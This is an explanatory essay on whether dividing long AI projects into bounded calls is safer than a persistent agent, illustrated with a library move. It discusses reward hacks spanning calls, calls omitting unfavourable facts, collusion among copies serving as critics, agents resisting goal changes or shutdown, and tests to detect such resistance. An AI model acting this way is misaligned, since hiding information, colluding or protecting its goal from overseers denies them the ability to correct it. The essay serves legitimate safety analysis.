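A single score for a long run makes it hard to tell which decision deserves credit. *COLLATOR* (2026) assigns credit more precisely by changing one field of the orchestrator's plan, such as the size of the model assigned to a piece, and comparing the final rewards. If the change lowers the reward, the original choice gets the credit. MONA instead restricts this kind of credit.

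In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), an orchestrator gives each new sub-agent a subgoal, selected context, a set of tools and a budget. The final reward arrives only after several sub-agents have started and finished, so training also uses the feedback each one returns. More frequent feedback doesn't by itself shorten the episode. In the MONA experiments, ordinary training used the same step-by-step rewards as MONA and still produced reward hacks that spanned two calls.

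Keeping the other models fixed, as *E³-Orch* does, doesn't remove the incentive to influence them either. The loan summaries influenced an untrained copy of the model, and an orchestrator could similarly learn to phrase instructions so that fixed models produce outputs that score well. None of this shows that these orchestrators have learned anything harmful, and companies may train their products differently.

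The risk depends heavily on how the chain is scored. If a program can reliably check the final answer, rewarding the whole chain mostly trains early calls to be useful. But if the score is a council's impression of twelve monthly reports, the reward can also train the call that compares suppliers to leave out anything that would make the later reports look worse.

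## Is a chain of bounded calls safer than a persistent agent?

A call that ends after a minute can still serve an aim that lasts a year if training rewards it for doing so, or if earlier calls pass the aim on in their notes. Keeping calls short is therefore not enough to make a chain safe. Drexler's case for dividing AI work also depends on who proposes, chooses and carries out each plan. His critics reply that any system that completes a hard year-long project is pursuing a goal, however its designer divides the work.

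### Intelligence without lasting goals

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that people expect an intelligent machine to have goals of its own because every intelligence they know came from evolution. Animals that fail to keep themselves alive leave no descendants, so self-preservation underlies all their other abilities. Training instead adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and developers keep the designs and datasets that produce useful systems. Neither process directly rewards a copy of a model for continuing to run. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task.

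Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his newsletter, he concedes that the first title dropped important qualifiers. The revised essay says that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. But Drexler claims that current training doesn't produce survival drives by default, and that people can organise highly capable AI so that it remains steerable.

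A long project needs some continuity, since a call in month nine needs a record of what the shelf supplier promised in month four. Drexler argues that the project needs continuity of knowledge, which doesn't require an entity that wants to keep existing. Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. This is true of a single call, but the library's harness makes a new call every month whether or not anyone is paying attention.

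The absence of lasting goals matters because some argue that advanced AI systems would, under certain assumptions, seek power in dangerous ways to achieve their goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review this argument. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* separates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it.

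Drexler accepts the argument for systems that persistently act on open-ended goals, but denies that intelligence alone makes a system act this way. A call that revises the library's timetable could conclude that a larger budget would help and say so in its answer without trying to get one. Drexler adds that completing an assignment on time and within budget isn't an open-ended goal, and that doing it well means using fewer resources. But this depends on how the assignment is worded. A call told to make the move "as certain as possible" could always use more money, more time and more influence over the council.

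He also thinks his critics have more to prove, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some practical design avoids this. That seems right if the question is whether people can use very capable AI safely at all. But a library or company choosing a system needs to know whether its own chain is one of the safe designs.

### Separate roles for planning and acting

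Drexler's open agency, which he proposed in 2023, divides a large task by role. After the builder finds the damp floor in month five, it would work roughly like this:

1. Several calls each draft a revised timetable.
2. Other calls look for faults in the drafts, such as a closure during the exams.
3. The librarian compares the drafts and the criticisms, then chooses one or asks for more.
4. Separate systems carry out single actions, such as rebooking the movers, each with a fixed budget and limited authority.
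5. Other systems compare the results with the plan and report to the librarian, who can ask for another round.

One very capable model could fill every role except the librarian's, because the design limits what each role may do, not how intelligent the system in it can be. A draft has no effect until a person selects it, and most drafts are discarded. Since each action is small, a model that usually does what people intend but occasionally makes a serious mistake might be good enough.

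Drexler thinks this arrangement also makes correction easier. A persistent agent might resist changes to its goal, but in an open agency the goal is part of the prompt, and any sensible plan already includes steps for revising it. He also wants information stored as readable descriptions, so that people can check where each item came from and how later calls used it. He admits this may be difficult, because readable memory may be less useful to a model than unreadable memory.

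Choosing among drafts gives the librarian limited control. Choosing one of four drafts conveys at most two bits of information about what she wants, so twelve monthly choices convey at most 24. Even if she could compare four billion drafts, choosing one would convey only about 32 bits. A timetable contains far more detail, and the models supply nearly all of it. If a fault appears in every draft, it will remain whichever one she chooses. She has more influence when she rejects all the drafts and explains why, or when she rewrites the goal.

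### Could the separate systems collude?

If the critics cooperate with the planners, separating their roles achieves little. Drexler discusses this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of his 2019 report. He lists conditions that make secret cooperation easier or harder. The table compares some of them with the simplest version of the library's chain, which uses one model for everything:

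| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The library's simplest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | One or two calls a month |
| Similar systems | Systems with different training and opposing tasks | The same weights in every call |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Each call can leave notes for the next |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Single decisions, with little view of the others | A decision each month, with a record of what happened |
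| Success even if some refuse to join | Failure if anyone refuses | No separate critic who could refuse |

The simplest chain falls on the less safe side of every row in the table. Its calls are bounded, but it lacks most of the features Drexler relies on. He recommends several competing planners, several critics with different training, and limited communication between them.

Suppose a plan contains a flaw, and each of five critics has a 50% chance of staying silent about it. If they decide independently, all five stay silent about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they are copies of one model and always respond alike, all five stay silent 50% of the time, so five critics catch no more than one would. This is true whether the copies cooperate deliberately or share a blind spot.

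Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, objected that designers shouldn't expect to outwit systems much smarter than themselves. If twenty superintelligent systems would all do better by cooperating, he expected them to find a way to do it. Drexler replied that this wasn't an argument against his proposal, and pointed to Christiano's request for explicit assumptions.

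Yudkowsky's objection assumes that the systems have goals that cooperation would serve and know enough about one another to cooperate. A call that receives one timetable, has no tools and returns a list of faults may lack both. The assumption is more realistic for agents like those in the July 2026 incident.

### Drexler's own warnings

Drexler's 2023 essays describe language models as having no goals of their own but warn that they can readily play characters that do. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories in which an AI deceives people or tries to take over the world. A prompt that resembles such a story could lead a model to continue it, taking real actions if it has tools. Drexler considers present training a worst case in this respect. The role-play stops when the call ends, unless the call has written something that leads the next one to resume it.

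He similarly warns that separate calls are independent trials only if nothing passes between them, so persistent memory breaks their independence. In a footnote, he imagines companies whose models read the internet and produce text that people then post online, where the same models can read it. The models would then share a memory that nobody designed.

*The Resource Frame* also lists conditions under which goal-directed behaviour can arise, including reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal over time, and pressure for profit. The first resembles how researchers train the orchestrators described in the previous section, so Drexler's claim about what happens by default may not apply to some of the systems people most want to use for long projects.

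His main worry, though, is that developers select systems that please people, much as breeders select domestic animals, and that a system that is very good at pleasing people can damage their judgement. In the library's case, the librarian might always choose the most reassuring of four drafts. If developers then train the planners on those choices, later drafts will become more reassuring, even if no call has a goal beyond writing a good draft.

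### Does the whole system want something?

In 2023 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued that the ability to complete long, difficult tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same fact. In his strictly behavioural sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky to illustrate this. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk as though it had a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

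By this definition, the library's chain counts as wanting the library to move, because the chain as a whole keeps working toward the move despite the damp floor, the exam month and the wrong shelf order. No single call deals with all of these problems.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture. A chain might therefore show agency even if nobody can find an agent among its calls.

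Soares had also argued that asking a model for advice, instead of letting it act, doesn't avoid the problem. The world is too complicated for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, just as nobody can write out every move of a chess game before it starts. A model that only answers questions can fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, or return a plan that includes running another reasoning system. Or it can take in each new observation and return the next action, but then it is steering events, and people need to know toward what outcome. Rolling planning works this way.

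His argument is alarming because he also claims that a system may reliably pursue a target other than the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception. He adds that a system skilled at getting around obstacles might treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

Other critics of Drexler's proposal point out that organisations have goals too. Corporations and totalitarian regimes can resist change effectively, and a system of well-behaved parts can still drift in a direction that none of them chose. Drexler uses human organisations as his model, so he needs to explain why an AI version would be easier to redirect. One possible reason is that bounded calls, unlike employees, have no careers or loyalties to protect. But a chain also has files and procedures, which in an organisation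 can preserve an old goal after everyone who chose it has left.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. Suppose someone asks a model which action would produce the most of some outcome X, and it gives an excellent answer that accounts for every obstacle. One can test whether the model wants X by asking the same question about a different outcome, Y. If it answers equally well, it was using a general skill at predicting consequences, and anyone who controls the prompt controls the goal. The usual arguments about AI risk require more than this skill, because they assume that people can't control or reliably test what the system wants.

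The behavioural definition correctly describes the calls in the library's chain as steering towards a move, but that doesn't mean they would resist a council that decided to cancel the move. Resistance would require an aim in the weights or the notes that the council can't change by editing the goal.

Defenders of Soares replied that a want is still a want even if people can read and change it. They agreed that a system with such wants would be very safe, but expected systems to become harder to read and redirect as developers train them more heavily on long tasks. Christiano's own view is compatible with this, since he thinks that a system trained to get high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it. He sees that training, rather than the length of the task, as the main source of danger.

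The discussion also included an example close to MONA. A developer wants a model to pursue a six-month objective, but a person rates each hour of its actions by how useful they look. The model might learn to seek a good rating for the current hour without aiming at the six-month objective, like a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps giving new directions. A critic replied that companies work this way only because employees do want something, usually to satisfy their bosses. That is fair, but an employee who wants to satisfy the current boss can still change direction when the boss does.

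### One capable component

A shorter objection is that one component will bring back the whole problem. People often quote this as Soares's reply to Drexler. It comes from a July 2022 post in which Soares answers an "Imaginary Eric" and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the people he is imagining. He expects that developers who divide AI into separate services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and produce services too weak to matter, or put enough general intelligence into one service that it has to be aligned in its own right.

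The real Drexler doesn't accept that choice. His design allows any role to be as intelligent as people can make it, and limits its authority and resources instead. He thinks a brilliant planner that returns a timetable and stops is still only a planner. Soares's objection applies if a planner that brilliant would also have an aim of its own, because it could then choose timetables that serve that aim and persuade the librarian to accept them.

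Soares's second reply in the same post is that even if people can use separated systems safely, he expects others to build systems without such separation, which would rapidly become more capable and cause a catastrophe first. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had raised a related doubt in 2019, questioning whether Drexler's separate AI services could match a general agent at open-ended work such as running a company.

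The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the fullest version of this argument in 2016. An agent that acts directly is faster than a tool that gives advice and waits for a person to act, which is why nobody approves each trade in high-speed trading. An agent can also become more intelligent, because it can choose what to observe, which data to learn from and how long to think. Competition should therefore push people to turn their tools into agents, even if the tools are safer.

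The experiments described earlier support Gwern for some kinds of work, such as planning in Minecraft, but not for others, such as financial analysis. Anthropic also found that newer models no longer needed resets, so a developer who keeps resets for safety may get no better performance in return. But the library gains almost nothing from a system that acts within seconds, because the floor needs weeks to dry. A company defending its network against an automated attack, however, could lose a great deal by waiting for approval.

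### Persistent agents with written goals

In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defended a kind of persistent agent they call a *language agent*. It is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to reason from them. It can pursue a project for months while its goals remain readable.

They argue that such agents reduce several familiar risks. Developers can state a goal in words instead of turning it into a numerical reward that an agent might satisfy in an absurd way. The language model already has a common-sense grasp of what the words mean. Anyone can also read the plan, whereas the goals of an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning are encoded in numbers that are very hard to interpret.

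If they are right, readable goals may matter more for safety than short calls. The librarian could inspect a persistent agent's goal file as easily as the prompts in a chain, so comparing a readable chain with an unreadable agent would exaggerate the benefit of dividing the work.

Their defence depends on the written goals determining what the agent does. They were writing about agents built around models that had mostly learned to predict text. When a developer trains the whole agent on long tasks, as some now do, the weights can acquire tendencies that aren't written in the goal file. One way to test whether the file determines the agent's behaviour is to edit it and see what changes.

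### Changing the goal between calls

Suppose that in month six the landlord offers to renew the lease, and the council decides to stay. The harness replaces the line "Move the library and return the old keys by the end of month 12" with "Renew the lease and repair the old building by the end of month 12". It changes nothing else, so the movers' booking, the shelf order and the builder's contract all still exist.

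What happens next depends on what else carries the old goal:

| System | Where the old goal remains | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with a one-page brief | In the list of commitments | The brief omits a booking that someone should cancel |
| Chain with free-text notes | In entries such as "NEXT: confirm the movers" | A call carries out the old instruction |
| Persistent agent with a full transcript | In months of work towards the move | The agent adopts the new goal but leaves old bookings in place |
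| Any system whose training favours moving | In the weights | The system keeps finding reasons to move |

If the chain with the brief cancels the movers and begins to plan repairs, the result partly supports both Soares and Christiano. The chain worked around obstacles to moving, and now it works around obstacles to staying, so in Soares's sense it wanted one thing and then another. But what it wanted changed because somebody edited a line of text, which is the kind of control Christiano has in mind.

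A system that fails to switch goals may just be continuing a pattern rather than defending its old goal. This could explain why some of Menon and colleagues' investment agents ignored a change of goal.

To separate inertia from resistance, a developer can give the system advance notice. Starting from the same files in month four, the developer runs the chain many times in each of three versions:

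- The prompts say nothing about a possible change.
- The prompts say that the council will decide in month six whether to stay, and wants to keep both options open until then.
- The prompts mention an unrelated council decision of the same length, such as the colour of the new front door.

The developer then counts the calls' actions in months four and five that would make staying harder, such as paying deposits that the library can't get back or leaving the landlord's offer out of a report. Suppose the calls pay such a deposit in 10% of runs in the first and third versions, but in 40% of runs in the second. The chain then seems to be protecting the move from the council, because inertia can't explain an increase that occurs only when the calls are told a change may be coming. The instruction to keep both options open is essential, because without it a call could reasonably interpret its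 job as securing the move as early as possible.

Researchers can run the same test on a persistent agent with the same model, tools and written goal. If only the persistent agent pays more deposits, dividing the work has reduced the resistance. If both do, the cause is probably something they share, such as the weights or the prompt wording. Rerunning the chain with neutral notes would show whether its notes are responsible.

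The test can miss an aim that fits both written goals. A chain that favours one shelf supplier could easily switch from a plan to move to a plan to stay, then recommend the same supplier for the repairs. So the developer also has to look for things that stayed the same when they should have changed. Carlsmith's worry about models that recognise a test applies here too.

### Where the two sides disagree

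Drexler and Soares both think that a very capable system with an open-ended goal that nobody can change would be extremely dangerous. They disagree about whether difficult projects require such a system. Drexler thinks people can supply the direction from outside, one decision at a time. Soares expects that anything good enough at overcoming obstacles will have a direction of its own, probably not the intended one.

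Soares's view would look weaker if chains completed hard, unfamiliar, year-long projects and still switched cleanly whenever someone edited the goal, even when they had advance notice of the edit. Drexler's view would look weaker if only models trained on whole projects could do such work, and those models began to protect their projects from changes. Success on short or familiar tasks does little to decide between the two views, because Soares expects strong wanting only where a system has to overcome many unforeseen obstacles.

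Gwern's argument could matter even if Drexler is entirely right about the technology. A safe design protects only the people who use it, and they might abandon it for a less restricted competitor that is faster or cheaper.

### What the safeguards cost

Some of the safeguards take little compute. If three calls draft a plan each month and two critics check each draft, the library needs nine planning calls a month instead of one, or 96 more over the year. With 8,000-token prompts, the extra calls process about 770,000 input tokens. The continuing agent in the earlier example processed slightly more than that in its last two turns.

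If a person took five minutes to approve each tool use, an agent that used tools 200 times in a task would wait nearly 17 hours. The person may also get tired and start approving everything. The librarian should therefore reserve her attention for the choice of plan and for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and let ordinary software enforce the budget.

The other safeguards mostly reduce ability:

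| Safeguard | What the project gives up |
|---|---|
| Different models for planning and criticism | The best available model in some of the roles |
| Short notes with fixed fields | Reasons and doubts that don't fit a field |
| Calls that can only write drafts | The ability to act while nobody is available |
| Small, reversible actions | Discounts and opportunities that require an early commitment |
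| Training each call on an overseer's approval | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise |

These drawbacks vary with the work. The library can pay the movers a little more for a booking it can cancel, and a letter to the builder can wait until morning. A software company might accept fixed notes and separate critics but not a requirement to approve every command, because its agents run thousands of them a day. It could instead give each session a disposable copy of the code and require approval only when a change goes to customers. This would keep most of the speed, but a long session could build up its own history before anyone reviews the result.
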